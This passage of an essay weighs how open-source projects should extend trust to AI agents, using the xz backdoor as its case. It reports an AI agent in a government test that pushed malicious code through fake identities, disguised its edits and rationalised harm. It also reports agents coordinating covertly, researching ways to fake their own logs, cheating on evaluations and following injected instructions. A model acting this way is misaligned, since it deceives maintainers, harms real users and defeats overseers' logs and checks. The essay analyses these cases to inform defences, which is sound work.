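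The incident restarted an argument about two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Daniel Berrangé, a Red Hat engineer, pointed out that after the xz backdoor people had proposed making it compulsory. Fedora had only recommended it to its "provenpackagers", who can change most of the distribution's packages. Another developer replied that much of this activity had happened in Bugzilla, which has its own accounts and may not support a second factor. Michael Catanzaro, who works on the GNOME desktop, used two-factor authentication everywhere except Fedora, because there it did not work properly with a GNOME login feature.

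Mandatory two-factor authentication would not have stopped the attacker behind Jia Tan, who was using their own account. It would make it harder to take over another contributor's account and use its track record, and attackers get into projects far more often through stolen logins than by earning trust.

### Malicious code from a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what new AI models can do, including how well they can attack computer networks. In July 2026 it was running an exercise in which an agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

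In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent left the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine Mythos 5 runs were involved, about one in five.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters developers normally use to block cyberattacks. Nobody can buy the models in that form. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it thought models trained to behave well would not need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise by permitted means. AISI says this mistake doesn't fully explain the attacks, because agents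 also attacked outsiders in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 opened a pull request containing malicious code in a real, public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used false identities to press one of them to approve the change. One of these identities was a second account that posed as another human user and endorsed the pull request, according to a passage from AISI's technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*).

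People stopped it. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused to merge it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only inside an isolated environment built for that purpose. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the testing systems and ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no evidence of real harm, but it says the margin was narrow in several cases because the outcome depended on somebody being careful.

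The agent's approach resembled the xz attack, but without the useful work. The agent had no track record, and all the behaviour AISI found took place between 25 and 28 July. The maintainer owed the account nothing and would lose nothing by refusing. Collin, by contrast, needed his helper's patches when the complaints began. The failed attempt is therefore good evidence that a maintainer can resist a stranger's invented supporters, but weak evidence about what would happen if an agent had first spent a year being helpful.

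AISI also found that one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these accounts. If one of the accounts had built up a history of good patches, the later agents would have inherited that track record without doing any of the work.

### Did the model know the maintainer was real?

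In August, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. An agent that mistakes a maintainer for part of a game is dangerous for a different reason than one that knows the maintainer is real and carries on anyway. A clearer instruction might be enough to correct the mistaken agent.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations at AISI. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often used invalid justifications to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

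This makes the innocent explanation hard to accept as it stands. An agent that decides it is in a simulation whenever that is convenient, without good grounds, could do the same when it deals with the next maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that invalid justifications could make agents harder to monitor, since someone reading the model's reasoning would find an excuse for the behaviour. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

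AISI (2026) therefore treats the incident partly as a failure of alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as intended and respects its limits. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026). Both organisations examined a small number of runs under unusual conditions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and it has no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

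### More to review, and the same reviewers

The daily problem for most maintainers is the number of changes to review, rather than agents that invent people. GitHub reports in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month. Reviewing one still takes a person about as long as it used to. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), who studied how projects regulate the use of AI, similarly write that code has become easier to generate but no easier to review.

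*Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) summarises a post by a maintainer of Home Assistant, a system for controlling devices in the home, about how the work has shifted. Contributors used to have to understand the code, write the change, test it and explain the result. That effort also happened to discourage people who weren't serious, and it left the reviewer with someone who could answer questions. With AI, contributors can send many more changes, but a maintainer still has to verify each one.

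The team behind Godot, a video game engine, had more pull requests than it could review long before agents arrived. It had "successfully ignored" the shortage of reviewers until AI made it worse, according to the Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026). The foundation also says that volunteers put up with the tedium of reviewing partly because they are teaching newcomers who may become maintainers, and that volunteers find it harder to give up a free evening to write advice for a machine.

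The foundation argues that language models cannot learn from specific feedback. This is a little too strong, because a project can put its advice in a file that agents read before they start, and Yang and colleagues list such instructions among the places where projects now set rules. But putting advice in a file does not train a person who might review other people's code two years later. Projects recruit maintainers from among their contributors, so if agents take over the small first tasks, a project could have plenty of patches but nobody to succeed its maintainers.

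The network tool curl had a similar problem with security reports. From 2019 it paid people who found vulnerabilities, awarding more than $100,000 in total for 87 confirmed cases. In earlier years over 15% of reports were valid, but from 2025 the share was under 5%. Curl's author, Daniel Stenberg, blamed the drop on a flood of low-quality AI text, or "slop". The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to invent vulnerabilities. Chiang reports that it still accepts pull requests from anyone, because no person looks at one until it has passed about 200 automated test jobs.

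Some of this may pass as the models improve. By April, Stenberg was calling AI-assisted security reports "really good", according to *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article in Pipeline Mag. Better reports do not necessarily mean less work, because a maintainer can dismiss nonsense in a minute but may need a week to deal with a correct report about a subtle flaw. The same article cites a Linux Foundation survey in which 64% of maintainers on large projects said reviews were taking longer.

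### Bans, disclosure and a person who answers for the code

The website Open Source Says No tracks projects' policies on AI. On 20 November 2026, Chiang found that it listed 221 projects, all either popular on GitHub or important infrastructure. Only 24 banned AI-generated contributions. Most of the others accepted them on conditions, such as disclosing the use of AI or having a person review the work.

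*The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, a survey by the analyst firm RedMonk, had similar results. It covers 87 organisations and found 72 formal policies. Most permit AI help, and the bans are concentrated in low-level system software, where reviewers are scarcest. These are large, well-known organisations, so the proportion of ordinary projects with a policy is surely lower. Even so, AI seems to have prompted projects to write down their rules, whereas few of the popular projects that Tan and colleagues examined had explained how a person could earn commit access.

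Godot has one of the stricter policies. In June 2026 it announced that it would forbid autonomous agents and require people to write all substantial code themselves. Using an agent already led to an automatic ban from its repository. Contributors may use AI for small tasks such as completing a line of code, but must disclose it. They may not use it to write messages to maintainers, except to translate their own words.

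Godot also added a rule, unrelated to AI, that anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs permission before working on a new feature or a major reorganisation of the code. Newcomers are supposed to start with bug fixes and documentation, so that they learn the code and the maintainers get to know them. This is a short path to trust, and it would have suited Jia Tan, the xz attacker, who was best at routine upkeep.

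Projects can easily defend a ban on AI contributions, but enforcing it is hard because nobody can reliably tell a careful programmer's code from a good model's. A maintainer can reject an agent that identifies itself, as Shambaugh did. Bans therefore mostly affect honest people and careless ones, but they are still useful because careless people send most of these contributions.

Fedora and the Linux kernel take the other main approach, which is to hold a person responsible. A policy Fedora approved in 2025 lets contributors use AI, but they must be open about it and are fully accountable for the result. Every kernel patch ends with a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit it. AI agents may not add that line. A person must review the generated code and sign for it, and a separate "Assisted-by" line names the tool.

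This has practical advantages over a ban. Maintainers don't have to guess how someone wrote the code. They know whom to ask about it, and if the answers are bad, they can stop accepting that person's work. Recording the tool also partly follows Przymus and Durieux's proposal to credit automated changes to the tool that made them, but the kernel's patches still name the person as author, so the person gets most of the credit.

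The rule works only if there is a real, reachable person behind the name. At Fedora, the responsible person said that somebody else had been using the account, and It's FOSS notes that the policy then could not be applied. In AISI's test, the people who vouched for the code did not exist. "Jia Tan" also took responsibility for every xz Utils release signed under that name, then disappeared when the backdoor was discovered.

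### Vouch

In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, who co-founded HashiCorp and now develops the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch. A project that uses it keeps a text file in its repository listing the people it accepts. Before a newcomer can open a pull request, someone the project already trusts has to add the newcomer's name. The project chooses which activities need a vouch and what a newcomer must do to get one. It can also list people as denounced, which blocks them.

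Projects can read one another's lists, so a contributor accepted by one project may not have to build trust from scratch in the next. Hashimoto's idea resembles the key signatures that Debian and the Linux kernel use, but applies much earlier. Debian asks for signatures when someone is about to receive upload rights, whereas a vouch lets someone submit a change, which a maintainer can still refuse.

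This would work well against a newly invented account. Changing names doesn't help a cheat, because an unlisted name starts with no access. Complaints from unlisted supporters also need not reach the maintainer. The approach leaves the decision with people who can talk to the newcomer.

Sharing the lists is riskier. Collin would have vouched for Jia Tan by early 2022, with excellent reasons, and any project that followed his list would have adopted his mistake without seeing his evidence. Trust in Kai Gritun could spread in the same way if one generous maintainer vouched for the account after merging a single good patch. A denunciation can spread just as easily, and the person denounced may have to appeal to projects they have never contacted. These problems are manageable as long as a vouch only allows someone to submit work, but they would become serious if projects began to accept it as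 a reason for closer trust.

### GitHub's limits on pull requests

GitHub began in February 2026 with two blunt settings, described in *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). Maintainers can turn pull requests off entirely or accept them only from collaborators, the people a project has already added. The second option protects maintainers' time effectively, but a project that uses it has to find future collaborators by some route other than their pull requests.

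Some projects had already tried milder restrictions. In January, the tracing project Jaeger limited first-time contributors to one open pull request at a time, raised the limit as they built a record, and removed it for those with enough history (Shkuro, 2026, *Introduce PR limits for new contributors*).

On 17 June GitHub offered a limit of this kind to everyone. A maintainer can set how many pull requests a user without write access (GitHub's term for commit access) may have open in a repository at once (GitHub, 2026). A user who reaches the limit has to close a pull request or get one merged before opening another. Drafts don't count, but pull requests that an agent opens for someone count towards that person's limit. In August GitHub let organisations set one limit for all their repositories (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

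Maintainers could put people on a bypass list to exempt them without giving them commit access. But keeping the list up to date is extra work, and GitHub wanted contributors to qualify automatically. It introduced two rules in a changelog entry of 28 October, which both Chiang and Pipeline Mag describe. A maintainer can exempt accounts older than a chosen number of days, or people with a chosen number of merged pull requests in that repository, and meeting either rule is enough.

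These exemptions turn a contributor's track record into a configuration setting. The stakes are low, because someone who qualifies can only add more work to the queue, and a maintainer still decides what to merge. But the exemptions would be very weak tests of trustworthiness. An account gets older without its owner doing anything, and a thief can steal an old one. The "JiaT75" account was nine months old at the time of Jia Tan's first patch to xz Utils, so it would already have passed most age limits.

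The rule about merged work is better because it counts only work in the same repository, so Kai Gritun's pull requests elsewhere would have earned no exemption. But the limit on open pull requests would hardly have constrained that agent, which needed only about one per project. GitHub acknowledges this gap and is looking for ways to catch people who spread pull requests across hundreds of repositories.

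In October GitHub also began to address forged author names on commits. The author's name is just text, so anyone with write access can enter a trusted maintainer's name. GitHub now records which account sent each commit, and a project can block a commit if the committer's address doesn't belong to that account, according to GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026). This exposes someone who forges a name, but not an intruder who has logged in with the real owner's password, which is what Fedora's contributor said had happened.

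### The rules applied to the four events

The rules work best against accounts that nobody knows:

| Rule | Kai Gritun | matplotlib | Fedora | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous agents | Applies if someone recognises an agent | Close to the reason for the refusal | Hard to apply to a known person's account | Hard to apply to an agent posing as people |
| A responsible person | Requires the operator to come forward | Requires the operator to come forward | The owner denied involvement | The people did not exist |
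| Vouch | Blocks it until someone vouches | Blocks the pull request but not the blog post | Probably no effect on a known contributor | Blocks it until someone vouches |
| Limit on open pull requests | Little effect at about one per project | Little effect on a single change | No effect on accounts with write access | Little effect on a single change |

Fedora's column is the weakest, and the Fedora event is the only one of the four in which faulty code is known to have reached a release. Chiang argues that excluding outside contributors solves the problem of volume but not the problem of trust, since the malicious releases of xz Utils and those of the Shai-Hulud worm came from accounts that projects already trusted. The four events support this. Chiang also worries that maintainers will mistake the new limits for a security measure, which seems reasonable since Jazzband gave safety as a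 reason for closing.

However, a maintainer with 20 pull requests to read will read them more carefully than one with 200, and careful reading stopped the malicious change in AISI's test. Nicholas Tindle of the AutoGPT project told GitHub that the limits had made his team want to review pull requests again. If many teams respond this way, the limits help security indirectly.

### The cost to newcomers

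Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose studied 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had labelled as AI slop, in 76 of 10,000 popular repositories. According to Pipeline Mag's summary, maintainers closed about 98% without merging them, half of those within about six hours. The high rate partly reflects how the sample was chosen, since a maintainer who calls a pull request slop has usually already decided against it.

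Maintainers closed 439 contributions without giving a reason, another 117 because they looked AI-generated, and 82 because of the author's profile. Bots closed 66 more for one of those last two reasons. One bot looks for new accounts and for people who have copied an unusual number of repositories in a day. An enthusiastic beginner could easily fit both criteria.

Nobody knows how many of the 1,786 came from such people. Only 4.1% of the authors protested, which suggests that most closures were fair, though a discouraged beginner may leave without protesting. Two repositories supplied about 42% of the sample, so the figures may partly reflect the habits of a few maintainers.

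Pipeline Mag would prefer projects to close pull requests for reasons that anyone can check without guessing who the author is. Some maintainers in the study already did this, closing 76 as duplicates, 67 for insufficient verification and 42 because the code did not build. Such checks are fairer to newcomers, and a machine can do some of them, but they would not have caught the xz backdoor. Version 5.6.0 built successfully on most systems, and its test files looked like a useful addition.

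## Should an AI contributor be able to earn more authority by its record?

An AI agent's record is weaker evidence than the same record would be for a person, mainly because the model behind an account can change overnight. But a project can test an agent in ways that nobody could have tested Jia Tan, so it needs to rely less on the record.

### Arguing from xz to AI

After the Fedora incident, programmers argued about the comparison with xz on a forum where tanelpoder had posted *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*. A commenter called marcus_holmes saw the incident as an early attempt at an xz-style attack, with an agent building the trust. He thought the agent was doing what somebody had told it to do, not running amok. Another commenter thought that pressure on maintainers becomes much more dangerous once an attacker can produce it in bulk and tailor it to each maintainer.

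Others were unconvinced. The commenter lukan suggested that the account's owner might have been covering up for an agent he had let loose, while jdub thought it looked like "garden variety disrespectful behaviour". A third sceptic took the agent's clumsiness as a sign that language models could not yet manage a long, patient attack. Someone replied that this might just be the one somebody caught. That is a fair reply, since lists of known human infiltrators also leave out those who were never caught.

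Enyedi also applies the xz case to AI, but focuses on components, arguing that AI will assemble much future software from existing parts, so people should certify those parts first. The argument does not depend on whether AI agents make good maintainers.

### Jia Tan was a person with a plan

Whoever ran the Jia Tan account seems to have had a goal from early on, and did two years of useful work to further it. An AI agent that has just finished a translation usually has no such goal for the next release. If its model, instructions and tasks all stay the same, its past work is a better guide to its future work than Jia Tan's was.

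But somebody else can supply the plan. One forum commenter wanted the headline to read "Someone using an AI agent ran amok", and expected that a person was behind both the stolen account and the agent. Another worried that a state could gain influence over a company whose model everyone uses and add backdoors to many projects. An outsider can also hide instructions in text the agent will read. A maintainer who wonders whether an agent is pretending has to consider its operator, its developer and anyone who can send it a message. A clean record does little to rule out an attack by any of them, because a patient attacker would produce one too.

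An agent can also form a plan during a task. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the model spent 34 hours in AISI's July test trying to get a backdoor into a real project. Nobody had asked it to deceive a maintainer. That is much shorter than Jia Tan's 28 months, but long enough to be a problem for a project that gives an agent its release key and doesn't check on it over a weekend.

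| | Jia Tan | An AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build a record | 14 months to the first direct commit | Days or weeks |
| Who acts under the name | Apparently one person or a small team | Whatever model the operator is running |
| Source of a harmful plan | The person behind the account | The operator, the developer, an outsider's text, or the task itself |
| Loss if caught | An invented name | The account, and perhaps the operator's reputation |
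| Testing before promotion | Only by watching real work | Many repeated trials |
| Private activity | Hidden from the project | Can be logged in full |
| Removal | Suspension after the backdoor became public | Possible in the middle of a task |

### Why an agent's record is weaker evidence

Good work used to be a useful signal because it took effort, but agents have made it easy to produce. "Kai Gritun" opened 103 pull requests in only two weeks. Contributors may not even have to do the work themselves. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) describes a personal AI assistant whose project grew so fast that some contributors had several hundred pull requests open at once. The project's badges showed how many changes a person had merged, and its maintainers treated them as a sign of trustworthiness. Vincent Koc, one of the maintainers, says that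 people then duplicated other contributors' pull requests to build their own credibility.

OpenClaw's maintainers now look for other evidence: a transcript of the contributor's conversation with the agent, screenshots, tests, and an explanation of the idea. Peter Steinberger, who started the project, doesn't care who wrote the code as long as the contributor "actually thought about this feature". This evidence covers one change, so a contributor has to supply it again for the next one.

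The model behind an account may also change without anyone in the project noticing, and models differ greatly. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores the work or crossing a boundary they should have respected. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and calculated the share of runs in which each model cheated. Some of the results below come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

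| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

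In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A maintainer's assistant could easily get a similar task.

If an operator switched from GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the account would keep its name and its list of merged changes, but the project would be dealing with a model that cheated in most test runs instead of about one in 125. Even Hydrogen and Neon, two Google models that Gray Swan dates six days apart, have cheating rates that differ by a factor of more than two.

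The exact figures deserve some caution, since the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8% and the scenarios offer chances to cheat that a routine patch may not. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. But the general finding is not unusual. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of AISI's own capability evaluations.

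An agent's conduct also depends on its instructions, which its operator can rewrite without leaving a trace in the project's history. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three different prompts and audited each of the 1,518 runs. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed what was forbidden and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under stricter instructions. A clean record is therefore evidence about a model together with its prompt, and changing either one weakens that evidence.

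An AI agent can mistake text in bug reports and comments for instructions, so an attacker can hide instructions there. In Gray Swan's tests, such attacks succeeded against one Nvidia model 94.3% of the time. Strangers' messages can sway people too, as they swayed Collin in 2022, but those complaints came over weeks and he had time to think them over. A hidden instruction that works on one agent will probably work immediately on every other copy of that model.

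Copies can also lead one another to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that any submission passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did.

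Rejecting a cheat helped only partly, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. Cheating also carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

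The 33% rate with no bad example suggests that Vaid's tasks made cheating tempting, so the percentages may not carry over to open source. The mechanism could carry over, because an agent working on a project can read its merged changes, and one shortcut that a tired maintainer lets through may become the pattern for many later changes. The mechanism also weakens the rule that two contributors must approve a change, because two copies of a model are much more likely than two people to make the same mistake.

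Copies can cooperate as well as imitate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the others. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, whereas Jia Tan's supporters on the xz mailing list sent eight emails.

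The last objection is that an agent has nothing to lose. In the discussion that tanelpoder started, LastTrain asked, "How could they ever earn trust?", since agents have no reputation in the real world, no family to support and no wish to avoid punishment. That is true, but it was nearly as true of Jia Tan, who lost an invented name and, as far as anyone knows, nothing else. The usual methods work on the honest majority of maintainers because they do have something to lose, but this is a weaker reason for treating an agent differently from a pseudonymous stranger. An agent's operator may also have a reputation and a job to lose, if the project knows who the operator is.

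### What a project can learn about an agent

With an AI agent, a project could come close to replaying the same situation many times and counting how often the agent misuses its authority, which was impossible with Jia Tan in February 2024. The project could make an isolated copy of its repository, give the agent working release rights there, and vary the circumstances by adding a rude user who demands a quick release, a bug report with a hidden instruction, or a test file that nobody would check. This would show what the agent does with release rights, whereas a list of merged patches shows only what it does without them. However, models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a problem that may be more common than the company believes, and Mythos 5 illustrated it by deciding, on poor grounds, that its real targets were simulated.

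An agent's actions can also be logged in full, including the ones that never reach the project. Collin saw about 500 finished commits but none of the work that led to them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through the complete transcripts of the company's own models for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

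Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

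That is far more than anyone will ever know about Jia Tan. It also shows that a log nobody searches properly looks the same as a clean one. An agent may also tamper with its logs. METR found that the OpenAI agents had done extensive research on editing or deleting their own transcripts, and had built working prototypes for faking records of their tool use. A log is good evidence only if the agent cannot write to it. In open source, the operator or the developer normally holds the log, so a volunteer sees only the transcript the contributor chooses to attach.

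A maintainer can revoke an AI agent's access in seconds, on a vague suspicion, without insulting a colleague of two years or losing the only other person who understands the build system. Collin would have found it much harder to revoke Jia Tan's access in early 2024. But revoking access doesn't remove a release that people have already installed.

Evidence from different projects can also be combined. A fault in one copy of a model is a warning about every copy, whereas misconduct by Jia Tan in libarchive would have counted against only one account. If 1,000 copies each made 300 clean changes, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on their fault rate at 1 in 100,000, which no human contributor could demonstrate. But the rule assumes that the 300,000 changes are independent, and changes made by copies of the same model are not. If a particular phrase in a bug report triggers the bad behaviour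 and none of the 300,000 tasks contained it, the clean changes don't show whether the model has that fault.

Public collections of failures are still crude. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from places such as GitHub and programmers' forums. Of these, 45 are labeled "test tampering" and 15 "hidden backdoors". A language model assigned the labels, and nobody has verified the events. The collection doesn't count the times agents behaved well, so it can't show how often they misbehave, but a maintainer could search it for a particular model before giving that model a key.

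### Three hundred clean merges and a new model

Suppose an agent has had 300 changes merged into a compression library, and nobody has found a fault in any of them. Its operator then replaces the model with a newer version and asks for release rights.

The record still supports several conclusions. The 300 changes are as good as they were the day before. The old version was competent at this kind of work, and its rate of faults that reviewers would notice was probably below about 1%. The same operator is still in charge, and that person picked sensible tasks and presumably dealt with the maintainers' questions. If the instructions and tools have not changed either, whatever they contributed should carry over.

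The record supports much weaker conclusions about the new version. Updates usually make models more capable, but their conduct can improve in one respect and worsen in another. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, compared with 14.1% for Opus 5, the model it replaced. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it also resisted prompt injection about as well as Opus 5 or better. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent, without the extra safeguards the company uses in production, it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison.

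This might well be a good trade for patches, because a maintainer will read them anyway and less cheating means fewer tests that pass for the wrong reason. It could be a bad one for release rights, because someone who had stolen the operator's password could ask the agent to add a backdoor, and the project would want it to refuse. The 300 merges don't show whether it would, since presumably nobody asked for a backdoor in any of them.

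Evidence about a new version accumulates quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that nine updates in ten leave the fault rate at 1% and one in ten raises it to 5%. A version with the higher rate has about a 5% chance of making 60 clean changes in a row, while one with the lower rate has about a 55% chance. After 60 clean changes, the probability that the update raised the fault rate falls from 10% to about 1%.

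The maintainer can test the new version of the model on 60 old changes instead of waiting for 60 new ones. For each change, the project can restore its code to the state before it, give the model the same task, and run the project's tests. This might take only an afternoon. The old solutions are public, so the model may have seen them in training, and Kouremetis caught models searching the internet for published answers. Using recent tasks and blocking internet access would make the test fairer.

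However, neither version's record shows how the agent would use release rights. Someone else accepted all 300 changes, so the record shows only how the agent behaves when a maintainer is about to read its work. The agent has never built, signed or published a release archive. Jia Tan's record had the same gap in early 2023, when Collin let the new co-maintainer start making releases.

### Who should hold the rights?

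One answer is that agents should never have this authority. In tanelpoder's thread, thewebguyd argued that autonomous agents should have no write access, "at least not yet", and Godot goes further by refusing their contributions. The best argument for this is that a project gives up little. Jia Tan built seven xz archives in about a year, and a person can publish that many releases without much trouble. An agent can still do most of the preparation. In return, nobody can publish a malicious version by tricking the agent or swapping its model. The project also doesn't have to study how often the agent cheats or wonder what its last update changed.

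This argument is strong for release rights but weaker for the many smaller permissions, such as labelling bug reports, where a mistake takes a minute to fix. It also assumes that a capable person is available. If a neglected package's only publisher has left, a careful agent might be better for its users than nobody.

The Linux kernel and Fedora hold a person responsible for AI-generated code. If that rule were extended to commit and release rights, agents could do the work while a person kept those rights. This would deal with the problem of the 300 merges, because the record would belong to a person, who stays the same when a company updates its model. That person can explain a decision, learn from criticism and lose the respect of colleagues. The project can also stop dealing with one person more easily than it can recognise the same model under a new account.

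Making a person responsible for an agent's changes doesn't give that person more time to review them. Someone who signs for 50 agent-written changes a week will read some of them badly, as any reviewer would. The xz case also showed that a name on every release adds little if the project knows only the person's email address.

In *The Two-Class Problem of AI Contributors*, Kai (2026), itself an AI agent, argues that some agents should build reputations as people do. Kai does not mention the similarly named Kai Gritun. The article distinguishes one-off submissions, whose senders will never answer a reviewer, from the work of agents that have a lasting cryptographic identity, respond to comments and come back. The nostr-tools project merged three of Kai's changes. Another project, NUTbits, rejected one that its maintainer called incomplete, and Kai accepts that the maintainer was right. Kai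 proposes signed statements that an agent's earlier work was good, which any maintainer could look up.

Open source has always judged pseudonymous people by their work, and it would be odd to ignore work only because a machine did it. A lasting identity also gives maintainers somewhere to send feedback and gives an agent's operator a reputation to protect, just as people protect theirs because newcomers must work to earn trust. Kai asks only that a maintainer may judge the fourth change differently after merging the first three.

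But after an update, the new model signs with the same key, and anyone who stole the key could use it too. The projects' statements would have to name the model version and lose most of their weight when it changed. Much of the lasting reputation would then belong to the operator. Statements about good patches would also be no evidence of how the AI handles releases, however many projects signed them.

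The remaining position is that an agent's authority should grow only for actions that somebody checks and can reverse. Among prominent figures, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which owns GitHub, comes closest to supporting it. His *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) argues that companies should treat AI models as insider risks, the term for employees and others who could do harm with access they legitimately have. His reason is that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, so the system around it should allow for both. He does not claim that the models "are necessarily malicious".

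Nadella wants to separate intelligence from authority. The controls on what a model may do should sit outside the model, where it cannot alter them. Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and the model can't change. No model should be the only check on its own work, and an authorised person should be able to stop it mid-task. Using models to check one another is worthwhile, but on its own it can result in one opaque system monitoring another.

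Nadella also wants no single model to control both what a system does and the evidence needed to judge it. Jia Tan came close to having both kinds of control over xz. The same account built the releases, received the bug reports, and gave the false explanation when Fedora's tests failed. A project that treated its co-maintainer as an insider risk, even without suspecting them of anything, would have split up those jobs.

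In November Nadella told an audience of bank customers and staff in Sydney that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026), which reports the speech, compares this with how organisations already treat staff. A brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights over the company's money, because ability and authority are judged separately. Open-source projects tend to judge both together, by rewarding good patches with the right to commit without review.

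Nadella writes about companies and does not say that a good record should lead to more authority, but the approach gives a fairly clear answer for the agent with 300 merges. The project could let it merge documentation and simple fixes once the tests pass and a different reviewer has agreed, since a maintainer can undo those. It could also let the agent choose a version number and draft the announcement. An automated service would build the archive from the repository, and a person would decide whether to publish it. Each time the model changed, the extra permissions would lapse until the new version had passed the replayed tasks, which would be insulting to a volunteer but does an agent no harm.

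This seems the best of the four, and it combines well with having a responsible person. It keeps the useful part of a record, evidence of competence at a particular job, without relying on the record when nobody will review the work. Enyedi's certified components apply a similar idea to building software. The most demanding check in that approach is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Enyedi gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, but considers such proofs too expensive for the vast majority of software.

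The main objection to the whole approach is that it takes staff. Nadella has in mind organisations with people to run the controls and read the logs, and Collin had no such people. In a one-person project, the "independent check" may be done by the same tired maintainer clicking a button, or by a second copy of the model that wrote the change. Such a project can still let a machine build its releases and leave the agent's other requests unanswered until it has somebody to check them.
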